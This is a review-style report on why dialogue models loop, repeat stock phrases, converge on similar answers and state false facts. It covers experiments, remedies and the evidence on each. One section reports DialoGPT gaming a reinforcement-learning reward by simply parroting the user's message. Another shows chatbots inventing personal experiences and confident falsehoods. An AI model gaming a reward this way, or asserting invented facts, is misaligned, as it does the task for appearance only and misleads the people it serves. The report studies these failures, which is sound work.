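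They used a transformer with 750 million parameters, trained on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They fed it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, each repeated 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability the model gave to each token at every repetition. For instance, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

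A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of its tokens, even in the strings of random words. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. The share of tokens that were the model's top choice, which greedy search would pick, followed the same pattern. Both measures levelled off after fewer repeats for sentences that were probable to begin with.

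Together with the dullness of probable text, this explains a loop step by step:

1. The decoder looks for probable text and produces a probable sentence.
2. That sentence is now part of the text the model continues from, which makes a second copy more probable.
3. Because the sentence was probable from the start, the increase is often enough to make the copy the best available continuation.
4. The second copy raises the probability of a third, and soon no other continuation can compete.

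Sampling interrupts this process because it tends to produce less probable sentences in the first place and sometimes picks a token that leads out of the loop.

Xu and colleagues suggested that the model has learned the shortcut of finding an earlier place where the same words occurred and copying what came next. Human writing rarely has the same sentence twice in a row (0.02 per cent of the time in their Wikipedia text), but names and set phrases recur often, so copying them helps the model predict the next token. The model starts to repeat itself when it copies from its own sentences in the same way.

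The experiment used encyclopaedia text and back-to-back copies, without another speaker's turns in between, but the conversation about Japan fits the pattern closely. Meena had already used "I'd love to go" for three countries or cities before it started repeating the sentence about Japan. Its input was also limited to the last seven turns. By the time the user asked "where else?", those turns included three of Meena's replies, all of them the sentence about Japan, and the European cities it listed earlier were no longer in its input. Sample-and-rank would probably have made the repetition worse, since a repeated sentence with a high probability is likely to rank first if it appears even once among the 20 candidates.

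#### A theory of loops, and its limits

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, had earlier approached loops mathematically. They simplified a language model to one in which each word depends only on the word before it. In such a model, text loops whenever it returns to a word it has already used and then takes the same path again. They measured the tendency to do this with a quantity called the average repetition probability:

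R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 …

B is a table of the probabilities that one word follows another, n is the size of the vocabulary, and ζ is the share of word pairs that can occur. ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up the probabilities of ending on the starting word, and the power 2k represents two trips round a loop of k words.

Greedy search leaves only one possible next word, so ζn equals 1. The division then no longer shrinks the terms, and R can become infinite. This is because if each word is always followed by the same word, the text loops forever once any word repeats.

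Fu and colleagues also identified "high inflow" words, which are likely to follow many different words. Once such a word appears in a text, it soon appears again. They argued that high inflow matters more than how common a word is, and that repetition therefore comes partly from language itself.

The theory predicts that, at a fixed temperature, discarding improbable words should increase repetition, because it concentrates the probability on fewer paths. This agrees with tests by Holtzman and colleagues, in which 0.2 per cent of GPT-2's texts looped when it sampled from its whole vocabulary, compared with 0.8 per cent when it sampled from the 40 most probable tokens.

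But a model that looks back only one word can't produce the effect Xu and colleagues measured, because it would give "oranges" the same probability after "love" however many times the sentence had already appeared. Fu and colleagues tried to extend their result to real language models by treating the influence of earlier words as small random deviations that average out to zero. Xu and colleagues later found that the deviations consistently favour repetition. The theory helps explain why greedy search is so prone to loops and how text might first return to a word, but it leaves out the feedback that keeps a loop going.

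Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for a common cause in the training data. They found a strong correlation between the amount of repetition in the training text and the amount in the model's output. When they kept a model from attending to some of the repeated words during training, it produced far fewer loops. They argue that remedies based on the other explanations work because they all penalise repetition in the training data. Their explanation is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, because learning to copy would help a model predict the repeated words in its training text.

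### How a reward turned DialoGPT into a parrot

DialoGPT's developers encountered an extreme form of copying while trying to make its replies less bland. In the human tests, they used a second model only to rank finished replies by how likely the user's message was given each reply.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using this probability as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces its own replies and a program adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely:

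reward = p(user's message | reply)

Researchers rewarded DialoGPT for replies that made the user's message easy to guess. The reward rose steadily, but the model ended up simply repeating the message, because no reply makes a message easier to guess than a copy of it. The reward did not account for whether the reply added anything.

Zhang and colleagues gave no figures for this experiment. They noted that the same kind of training had not collapsed so easily with an older type of network. They guessed that transformers get trapped in such solutions because they are so powerful, but did not test this explanation. Ranking probably avoided the collapse because the candidates came from the ordinary model, which would rarely produce a plain copy of the message.

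The parroting run does not explain why the released BlenderBot claimed to own a dog, because BlenderBot was not trained with that run's reward. Copying earlier text as a shortcut is a more plausible cause, since the model's input includes the user's words as well as its own. People also often reply to a remark about a pet by mentioning their own, so the training conversations may have encouraged the claim. No experiment on BlenderBot tested which of these explanations is correct.

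### People repeat each other too

Some repetition is normal in conversation. Speakers settle on shared names for things and reuse each other's phrases, which helps them check that they understand each other. *Attribution and Alignment* (Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which people generally preferred computer-generated dialogue with more of this reuse, although too much made it sound unnatural.

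One study examined transcripts of 1,155 telephone conversations and 128 dialogues in which one person described a route on a map to another. It split them into samples of ten turns and compared each turn with those before it. On average, about 13 per cent of the words in a turn also appeared in a given earlier turn. Speakers repeated their own individual words more than their partner's. However, they repeated their partner's phrases of two or more words more than their own, and did so less as the distance between the turns grew.

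Molnar and colleagues then had DialoGPT, GPT-2 and a third model, OPT, write the tenth turn. After fine-tuning on the transcripts, the models reproduced some of the human pattern, and DialoGPT improved the most. But they were less selective than people. Their repetition depended strongly on how often a phrase had already occurred in the sample, while people were more likely to repeat longer phrases. In the map dialogues, people's nearby repetitions also tended to be specific to the task, and only GPT-2 showed the same tendency, weakly. Because the researchers used plain sampling, they could not attribute these differences to a search for probable text. However, the transcripts were of speech, and DialoGPT had learned from Reddit. Before fine-tuning, it predicted the transcripts so badly that its results are weak evidence of how it behaved in an ordinary text chat.

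It was natural for Meena to reuse "I'd love to go" when the user moved from India to Japan, but a fault to repeat it when the user asked a different question. People repeat words in response to what their partner has just said, and are less likely to do so as the conversation moves on. In a loop, the model repeats its own words, and each repetition makes another more likely. Stopping a chatbot from ever repeating its partner's words would therefore not be an improvement.

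### What happens inside the model

Researchers have since looked for the parts of a language model that do the copying. A transformer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some of these, called induction heads, attend to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, which makes the same continuation more likely. This closely resembles the shortcut that Xu and colleagues had proposed.

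Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, searched for neurons with a similar role in four language models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and compared every neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the loop began and the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity grew as the loop went on.

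To test whether these neurons helped cause the loops, Hiraoka and Inui switched them off at the point where repetition started. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, and did little damage to the models' general ability to predict text. Most loops still occurred, however. Raising the neurons' activity increased repetition. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence normally and then began to copy sentences from earlier in the text, which suggests that the neurons promote copying and don't just make the model repeat its last few words. Raising the activity of randomly chosen neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, though less.

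Repetition neurons and induction heads were only loosely connected. They were partly concentrated in the same layers in Google's Gemma-2B, but the layers did not match strongly in Pythia and Llama models.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether all loops work in the same way. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and had the models continue the text using greedy search. The models fell into repetition in 82 per cent of cases. For each loop, the researchers then made a second prompt containing only the repeated sequence, written twice. Both prompts led to identical output, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop had started.

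In both conditions, the probability of the repeated tokens rose with every cycle, as Xu and colleagues had found. After ordinary text, this probability was high from the beginning, while after the artificial prompt it started lower and became high only as the copies accumulated.

The attention heads differed too. In the 1.4B model, two heads supported repetition in both conditions, but after ordinary text they became fully active only once the sequence had appeared twice. Other heads were important in only one condition. After ordinary text, many heads contributed a little to the loop and none strongly counteracted it. After the artificial prompt, a few heads counteracted the repetition, and their effect grew with each cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts a natural loop and that the copying mechanism contributes once there is repeated text to copy.

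These findings largely confirm the older explanations and help to connect them. The high initial confidence after ordinary text is consistent with Holtzman and colleagues' argument that probable text is repetitive. The rising probabilities and late-arriving heads match the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues described. However, the newer work contradicts the idea that one mechanism causes every loop. It also covers only loops within a single text, in models not trained as assistants, so the 82 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often a current chatbot repeats itself.

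Loops still occur in newer systems, at least in small ones. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a study of compact models that read text from images, shows output in which one token or sequence repeats indefinitely. Its review of earlier research concludes that the problem has no single root cause and that decoding failures don't fully explain it.

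## How well do the remedies for repetition work?

Developers can reduce repetition by having a chatbot generate several replies and choosing among them, by restricting what the decoder may generate, or by changing the training. The first two methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so they require no retraining, but only a change in training alters the probabilities that make repetition likely. The developers of DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot tried all three methods, and each reduced some kinds of repetition but not others.

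### Choosing among finished replies

On the fixed set of short contexts, Meena's sample-and-rank method, which keeps the most probable of 20 random replies, scored about 10 points higher on SSA than taking a single random reply. Twenty candidates seem to be enough to discard replies spoiled by an odd token, while keeping enough randomness to avoid the dull replies that beam search produces. Adiwardana and colleagues found that ranking 400 candidates made the replies less sensible and brought little gain in specificity.

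Sample-and-rank does not address cross-turn repetition, because it ranks replies only by probability. Meena (base) was already using sample-and-rank when it kept repeating itself about Japan.

Google then made two changes to Meena. The first limited sampling to the 40 most probable tokens and raised the temperature from 0.88 to 1, which increased Meena's SSA from 72 to 74 per cent. The second was a rule that rejected any candidate reply that shared a long common subsequence with an earlier turn, meaning a series of words that appears in the same order in both, even if other words come in between. "I'd love to go to Japan too" and "I'd love to go to Japan" share nearly all their words in order, so such a rule can catch the loop about Japan. It can also catch the joke whose punchline stayed the same while the animal changed.

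Adiwardana and colleagues credited the rule with raising SSA from 74 to 79 per cent and thought it had dealt with most cross-turn repetition. The full version of Meena also ran a classifier that removed potentially toxic candidates, so the test did not isolate the rule's effect, though a toxicity filter seems unlikely to explain much of a five-point gain in ordinary small talk. The rule also works only when at least one candidate doesn't repeat an earlier turn, and it misses old ideas expressed in new words and phrases that Meena uses with everybody.

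DialoGPT's reranking targeted bland replies by favouring those that made the user's message easiest to guess, an approach called maximum mutual information. Bayes' rule shows why this penalises blandness:

p(message | reply) = p(reply | message) × p(message) / p(reply)

The message is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends on p(reply | message) divided by p(reply). This ratio measures how much more common a reply is after this message than in general. In the earlier example, 4 per cent of people answer "How old are you?" with "I don't know". If this phrase makes up 0.5 per cent of all replies, its ratio is 8. If "Twenty-five", with 1.6 per cent of the answers, makes up 0.01 per cent of all replies, its ratio is 160. "Twenty-five" therefore ranks well above "I don't know", even though "I don't know" is the more probable reply to the question.

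Microsoft's judges preferred the reranked replies to those of the plain 345M model by 54 to 41 per cent on informativeness, and by the same margin on human-likeness. In a separate automatic test, Zhang and colleagues found that reranking raised a measure of distinct two-word sequences from 26 to 46 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for people. That measure is weak evidence of better conversation, because beam search scored even higher, at 49 per cent, yet the judges liked its replies less than the plain model's. The reranked replies were also longer, averaging 17 words instead of 12, and length alone may explain some of the judges' preference for them.

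These votes on single replies can't show whether reranking reduces repetition across turns. Reranking could make a chatbot copy its partner more, as happened to an extreme degree when Microsoft used the same score as a training reward.

### Blocking repeated phrases

A blocking rule acts earlier, while the decoder is still generating the reply. At each step, it rules out any token that would complete a sequence that has already occurred. BlenderBot's rule covered sequences of three tokens. If "love to go" had already appeared, for example, the decoder could not add "go" after "love to" again.

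Roller and colleagues tested the blocking of repeated sequences by having the 2.7B BlenderBot talk to itself with and without it, then asking judges which version they would rather talk to. Judges were evenly split on blocking sequences from earlier turns. They preferred blocking repeats within a reply by 54% to 46%, and doing both by 59% to 41%. None of these results was statistically significant, with about 140 judgments per comparison, but the researchers kept both kinds of blocking in their later tests.

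"Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot" calls blocking repeated phrases a "band-aid", since BlenderBot still claimed, in different words, to have the same pets and tastes as its partner. Blocking also can't stop stock phrases from recurring in different conversations, because it checks only the current one. BlenderBot was already using blocking when it produced the stock phrases that the researchers counted.

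Blocking made a much clearer difference in an earlier experiment with a weaker chatbot. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues tested 28 versions of a chatbot that used an older type of neural network, trained on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and then on conversations between crowdworkers playing assigned characters. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns, then answered questions about qualities such as fluency, listening and how much they had enjoyed the conversation.

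Their method, weighted decoding, can discourage repetition without banning it. The decoder adds a bonus or penalty to the score of each possible next word:

score(word) = log p(word) + w × f(word)

Here f is 1 if the word would complete a two-word sequence that the chatbot used in an earlier turn, and 0 otherwise. A negative weight w makes such words less likely, and a weight of minus infinity blocks them. The table gives the results for several weights. Engagingness is the crowdworkers' average rating, from 1 to 4, of how much they enjoyed the chat.

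| Setting | Repeated word pairs (%) | Replies containing a question (%) | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no penalty | 46.9 | 80.9 | 2.35 |
| Weight −0.5 | 19.7 | 73.0 | 2.56 |
| Weight −1.25 | 4.6 | 61.2 | 2.91 |
| Weight −3.5 | 0.8 | 48.9 | 2.95 |
| Complete block | 0.0 | 46.0 | 2.96 |
| People | 4.7 | 28.8 | 3.31 |

Without a repetition penalty, nearly half of the word pairs in the chatbot's replies had already appeared in its earlier turns. Most of the improvement in engagingness came from reducing this share to the human level. Reducing it further made little difference, and with only about 100 ratings per setting, the gaps between the three strongest penalties could easily be due to chance.

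See and colleagues concluded that repetition was the biggest limit on the quality of simple neural chatbots. BlenderBot probably gained less from blocking because it was a far stronger model and already repeated itself less. Penalizing both repeated word pairs and repeated single words raised the older chatbot's humanness score from 1.81 to 2.50 out of 4, still well below the 3.40 that people scored.

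Preventing the chatbot from repeating itself had little effect on how much it copied its partner. The share of word pairs taken from the partner fell only from 12.9 to 9.6 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent in human conversation. Removing this copying entirely took a separate rule against it, together with a stricter rule against repeats inside a reply. The version with both rules scored 2.73 on humanness, the highest of all 28 versions.

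### Why blocking can suppress questions

As the penalty for repetition increased, the chatbot asked fewer questions. Many questions begin with the same words, such as "do you" or "what is", so penalizing repeated word pairs makes the chatbot less likely to ask another question. At first this brought its rate of questions closer to that of people, who ask fewer, but See and colleagues wanted to control repetition and question-asking separately.

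The researchers used conditional training to control how often the chatbot asked questions. Each training example carried a label from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning that every reply should contain a question. The model learned what the labels meant, so a developer could set one during a conversation. With repetition control on, the chatbot asked a question in only 80 per cent of its replies at setting 10. The researchers then stopped penalising repeated word pairs during the search and used the penalty only to rank the finished candidates. The rate of questions rose to 99.5 per cent, while repeated word pairs rose to 7.6 per cent.

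Crowdworkers most enjoyed a version of the chatbot that asked a question in about 66 per cent of its replies, more than twice the human rate. It scored 3.07 for engagingness, compared with 2.89 for the same chatbot with repetition control alone. Even when nearly every reply contained a question, only 12 per cent of crowdworkers said the chatbot asked too many. See and colleagues cautioned that people may be less tolerant of questions when they have not been told to get to know each other, as they were in the experiment.

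Conditional training did not work for repetition because the human conversations in the training data contained too few repetitive replies for the model to learn what the label meant. Weighted decoding needs no such examples, but it can make a model produce nonsense. The researchers also used it to favour rare words, hoping to make replies less generic. In answer to someone studying law, the ordinary chatbot wrote "That sounds like a lot of fun!", while one with a high weight on rare words wrote "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". Judges found a version with a more moderate weight more interesting than the repetition-controlled chatbot 84 per cent of the time, though its replies made somewhat less sense.

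### Making replies longer

BlenderBot's most successful decoding rule blocked the token that ends a reply until the decoder had written a minimum number of tokens. This ruled out very short, evasive answers but did not target repetition directly.

In BlenderBot's conversations with itself, judges preferred a minimum reply length of 20 tokens to no minimum by 83 to 17. A minimum of 40 did about as well (82 to 18), a minimum of 10 did less well (68 to 32), and a minimum of 5 made no significant difference. Roller and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the length of a person's next reply and set the minimum accordingly. The better of two versions of this method won by 81 to 19 and varied reply length more naturally, but they chose the fixed minimum because it was simpler.

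Setting a minimum length makes replies less dull but doesn't prevent repeated phrases. All the stock phrases that Roller and colleagues counted came from a model with the 20-token minimum. A longer reply also gives the chatbot more chances to repeat itself, so the minimum works best alongside blocking.

### Training the model to avoid unwanted words

Choosing and blocking leave the model as likely as before to propose the repetition. Unlikelihood training tries to change the model itself. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that a person actually wrote, and it lowers the others only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If the right token has a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, whether the remaining 0.8 belongs to thousands of different words or mostly to one overused word. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for a list of unwanted tokens:

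loss = −log p(right token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over the unwanted tokens c

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.2 and an overused one has 0.6. The ordinary loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and the penalty before weighting is −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.92. With α at 0.25, the value used for BlenderBot, the total is 1.61 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 1.84. If the overused token's probability fell to 0.1 and the right token's stayed the same, the ordinary loss would not change but the total would fall to 1.64, so the penalty favours lowering the overused token's probability.

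The result of unlikelihood training depends on which tokens researchers penalise. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, tried several options on a transformer trained on 2.2 billion Reddit examples. To reduce copying, they had the model write replies and penalised tokens in any sequence that already appeared in the conversation or in the assigned character's description. To reduce loops, they penalised sequences that had already appeared in the same reply.

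In conversations between assigned characters, penalising both copying from the context and repetition inside replies cut copying by 69 per cent and repetition by 89 per cent, while perplexity hardly changed. In conversations about Wikipedia articles, penalising only copying reduced the copied share from 44 to 23 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for people. But repetition inside replies rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per cent, which suggests that one kind of repetition partly replaced the other. Penalising both avoided this increase but left more copying, at 31 per cent.

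The largest improvement came in long answers to questions, where there is more text in which loops can develop. Repetition within these answers fell from 62 to 5.5 per cent, and human judges preferred the less repetitive answers to the ordinary model's in a test with 150 comparisons.

Li and colleagues also used the method against overused words. They chose a group of frequent words that makes up 40 per cent of the words people use. The ordinary model used these words 49 per cent of the time, and the strongest penalty brought this down to the human level. That penalty also raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4 and reduced the overlap between the model's words and those of the human replies. The rarest words remained underused, at 7 per cent instead of 10. Weaker penalties did less damage but reduced the overuse less. In tests with whole conversations, judges significantly preferred two of the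 versions trained this way to the ordinary model.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, is a simpler way to get rarer words. It draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level p. When the two methods used frequent words at a similar rate, replies from nucleus sampling overlapped less with the human replies than those from unlikelihood training did, though word overlap is a poor guide to the quality of conversation.

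#### Using the same loss against contradiction

The list can also consist of whole sentences that the model should not produce. Li and colleagues took pairs of sentences that people had labelled as contradictory or compatible, and penalised every token of the contradictory ones. They then gave the model a statement and compared the probabilities it assigned to two possible continuations.

Before unlikelihood training, the model gave a compatible but unrelated sentence a higher probability than a contradictory one only 18 per cent of the time. Training raised this to 78 per cent. The initial figure was probably low because the model tends to copy, and a contradiction often reuses most of the original words. For instance, after a statement that included "I do not like running though", the ordinary model gave "I love running" a slightly higher probability than "I despise running". After unlikelihood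 training, "I despise running" was much more probable.

With full conversations as context, the improvement was smaller, from 37 to 70 per cent. Both tests used sentences that the researchers supplied, so they measured whether the model assigned a low probability to contradictions. They did not measure how often it contradicted itself in a live conversation.

#### Unlikelihood training in BlenderBot

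Roller and colleagues applied the method to BlenderBot's stock phrases. During training, a program kept a running count of the word sequences the model produced and penalised the model for those it used more often than people did. The table compares how often some of these phrases appeared in conversations with crowdworkers.

| Phrase | Ordinary training | Unlikelihood training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
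| Do you have | 110 | 60 | 6 |
| What do you | 57 | 20 | 6 |
| What kind of | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| That sounds like | 36 | 37 | 0 |
| I like to | 36 | 9 | 2 |

The effect was uneven. "Do you have" became much rarer, but "What kind of" barely changed and "That sounds like" did not become any rarer. Across the 15 phrases that the researchers counted, some of which overlap, the total fell from 758 to 467, compared with 56 for people. This may overstate the improvement. The researchers counted the phrases that the ordinary model used most, so they would have missed any new ones that the retrained model had begun to overuse.

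Human judges did not clearly prefer BlenderBot with unlikelihood training. With the training, its engagingness score against Meena fell from 75 to 64 per cent, while its humanness score rose from 65 to 70. Against human conversations, its engagingness score barely changed, from 49 to 48 per cent. When the two versions each talked to themselves, judges preferred the one with unlikelihood training by 54 to 46 per cent, but the difference was not significant.

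Roller and colleagues attributed the lower engagingness score partly to their test, in which judges could not notice phrases recurring from one conversation to the next. Another possible reason is that many of the suppressed phrases begin questions, and See and colleagues found that crowdworkers in short chats enjoyed a chatbot that asked a lot of questions. No experiment tested this explanation on BlenderBot.

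The method also did not change BlenderBot's habit of agreeing with its partner. The researchers suggested using unlikelihood training against this as well, with a list based on copying from the conversation. But such a list would penalise only repeated wording, so it would miss ideas repeated in different words, as blocking does.

### Sameness in current assistants

Just as earlier chatbots repeated stock phrases, current assistants often give different people similar answers to open-ended requests. A user may never notice, because each answer can look original on its own.

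In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as for a slogan or a short product description. They tested more than 70 models, reporting 25 in detail, and had each model answer 100 of the requests 50 times each. To compare the answers, they used another model to turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical.

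In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 for each pair of models. For example, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

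The models produced these answers by sampling at a temperature of 1 rather than searching for the most probable text. Sampling had been enough for Meena to produce ten different answers about the ocean, so the sameness in newer models seems to come more from the probabilities they have learned. However, Jiang and colleagues limited the sampling to the most probable tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability, which could also have reduced variety.

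#### How much sameness is there?

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the average similarity of about 0.8 but disputed its meaning. Jiang and colleagues had compared this figure with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a subject and a format.

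A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, so a score above 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers contain the same idea. But the answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't account for all of their similarity.

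The two groups also disagreed about how models respond when asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters of answers, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave a similar request to 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river and 13.6 per cent a weaver, while the rest used many less common images. Some answers offered several metaphors. In 2,150 answers from the original study, 90 per cent mentioned a river and only 3 per cent mentioned weaving. These figures correct the description of two clusters but make the preference for one idea appear stronger. However, time was an unusually favourable example for showing repetition, because its answers were among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

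Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also choose that comparison very often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them. Without a human comparison, these results show that current models favour certain ideas, but not that they do so more than people.

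#### Does preference training cause it?

Preference training could make answers more alike even when people have no shared favourite. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the assistant to produce answers that the model scores highly. If the reward model scores one of several equally good answers slightly higher, this training will favour that answer every time.

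Jiang and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. Reward models' scores matched human judgments less closely when raters considered the answers about equally good or disagreed with one another. Some of this drop is expected because correlations usually weaken when scores cover a narrower range. But Jiang and colleagues also describe reward models as giving different scores to answers that people value equally, which is the error that would lead an assistant to favour one of them.

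Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the sameness open. They did not compare models before and after preference training, so they can't tell how much of it that training causes. They cite earlier research that links sameness to preference training, to a lack of variety in training data, and to training on text written by other models. Shared or machine-written training data would also help explain why models from competing companies resemble one another.

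#### What have researchers tried?

Min-p sampling is another remedy that changes the decoder. It discards tokens whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most probable token's, which allows a higher temperature with less risk of nonsense. When Jiang and colleagues used it with a temperature of 2, extremely similar answers became less common, but 61 per cent of the similarity scores were still above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues questioned whether this was a good test of what decoding can do. They cite an earlier reanalysis, which concluded that the human ratings collected by min-p's developers do not show that it increases variety.

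Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the request in five ways, which they tested on 12 subjects and 15 models. One version told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, and another asked it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then take a different approach. All five increased the measured variety of the answers. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the strongest rewordings.

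The effective number of distinct ideas (how many equally common ideas would give the same variety) rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but the change was not statistically significant. The share of answers that could not be sorted also rose, from 20 per cent to around 40, which makes the comparison less certain. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good. Rewording made the favourite idea less dominant, but some of the added variety may be only in the language.

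A company can add such instructions to every request automatically, so users would not have to write them. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also change training so that answers vary by default. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the *Artificial Hivemind* study offers no evidence that this would work, since it did not test any change in training.

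## Why do these chatbots state false facts?

None of the remedies for repetition checks whether a reply is true, and some may make false replies more common. Researchers use "hallucination" for false statements and for two other faults, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which of the three it includes.

### Three meanings of hallucination

A hallucination, in the most common sense, is a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

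In research on chatbots that answer from a document, a hallucination is any statement by the chatbot that the document does not support, even if it is true. For example, if a chatbot receives a paragraph on the history of Rome that doesn't mention the city's population, a reply giving the correct population counts as a hallucination.

A chatbot can also invent personal experience. In a conversation published by Adiwardana and colleagues, Meena told a joke, and the user asked where it had heard it. Meena said it had been at the mall and "heard it in the food court". Many people whose writing was in Meena's training text could have said this truthfully. The claim is false only because a program made it, so no reference work would contradict it. Facebook partly intended BlenderBot to make similar claims, such as having a job or a family, because it gave the chatbot a short description of a character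 to play.

### BlenderBot's documented errors

Roller and colleagues published several examples of factual errors made by the 2.7B BlenderBot. When they asked about Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, it described him as an Italian footballer. It described Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer. An experimental version that read Wikipedia got both right. In a chat with a crowdworker, the 2.7B model wrongly said that two survival games, The Long Dark and The Forest, had the same makers.

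The researchers chose the questions about Zaremba and Tobin to expose the problem. Such errors were easy to provoke but rare in the crowdworkers' chats, partly because BlenderBot often changed the subject. The researchers suspected that it learned this from ConvAI2, a fine-tuning dataset of conversations in which people playing assigned characters change the subject in the same way.

Google's tests required little factual knowledge, and the fixed set of contexts it used for Meena did not include questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. The chatbots rarely made errors in these tests, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable.

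### How a model stores facts

BlenderBot's knowledge is stored in weights that make some tokens more probable than others in a given context, so it has no entry for a person such as Wojciech Zaremba that a program could look up or correct. If a fact appears often in the training text, such as that George Washington was the first US president, training concentrates the probability on the right tokens. If a fact about a person appears once or never, the model may still have learned that answers to such questions give a nationality, a profession and perhaps a place of birth.

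Suppose that, after a question about an unfamiliar person, a model gives "footballer" a probability of 20 per cent, "singer" 10 per cent and "researcher" 1 per cent. If those are the real proportions among the people such questions are about, no other probabilities would predict the training text better without more information about the person. The training objective therefore favours them, even though an answer chosen from them will usually be wrong. BlenderBot's answer about Zaremba may have arisen this way, though nobody traced its cause.

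*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer example of a plausible answer replacing a true one. When asked to name the only British medal winner at the 2010 Winter Olympics, the 2.7B BlenderBot answered, "That would be Michael Phelps. He was born and raised in Birmingham, England." Phelps is an American swimmer who competed in the Summer Games. But he is strongly associated with Olympic medals, and a British medallist would probably come from somewhere like Birmingham. The second sentence of the answer continued from the mistake in the first.

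BlenderBot's minimum reply length made its replies less dull but probably made this problem worse. Mielke and colleagues point out that a reply of at least 20 tokens can't be a plain "I don't know". When they asked how many Von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, BlenderBot said it was not sure, but it had to add something more and falsely claimed that the film was based on a novel by James Fenimore Cooper.

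Some other errors come from the training data. It may be outdated, as in DialoGPT's answer about the 2018 World Cup, or it may include false claims from online text that the model learns to repeat.

### How decoding affects the truth of a reply

In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) tested whether the decoding method affects how often a language model writes true sentences. They gave models the title and first sentence of each of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017 and had the models continue the text. An automatic fact-checker then compared the first five sentences of each continuation with Wikipedia and labelled each sentence as supported, refuted or impossible to check.

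The table shows the results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on news articles. The last column compares the number of different four-word sequences with the number in Wikipedia's own text, so a low figure means a lot of repetition.

| Text | Supported, out of all sentences (%) | Supported, out of checkable sentences (%) | Variety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 13.0 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
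| Beam search | 25.5 | 84.5 | 26.8 |
| Delayed beam search | 17.5 | 79.0 | 50.4 |
| Wikipedia | 36.6 | 93.0 | 100 |

Beam search produced almost twice as many supported sentences as top-k sampling, but much of the difference came from repeating the same facts. When Massarelli and colleagues counted each fact only once, 11.9 per cent of sentences were supported for beam search and 11.1 per cent for sampling. Beam search therefore stated hardly any more true facts, but it made fewer false claims. Even without repeats, Wikipedia supported 82 per cent of its checkable sentences, compared with 69 per cent for sampling.

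The researchers suggested that sampling does the most harm when it picks a random token in a sensitive place, such as the middle of a name. They sampled from only the two most probable tokens at each step, and found that a wider choice made the problem worse. Google ran DialoGPT with a choice of ten tokens and the full version of Meena with 40.

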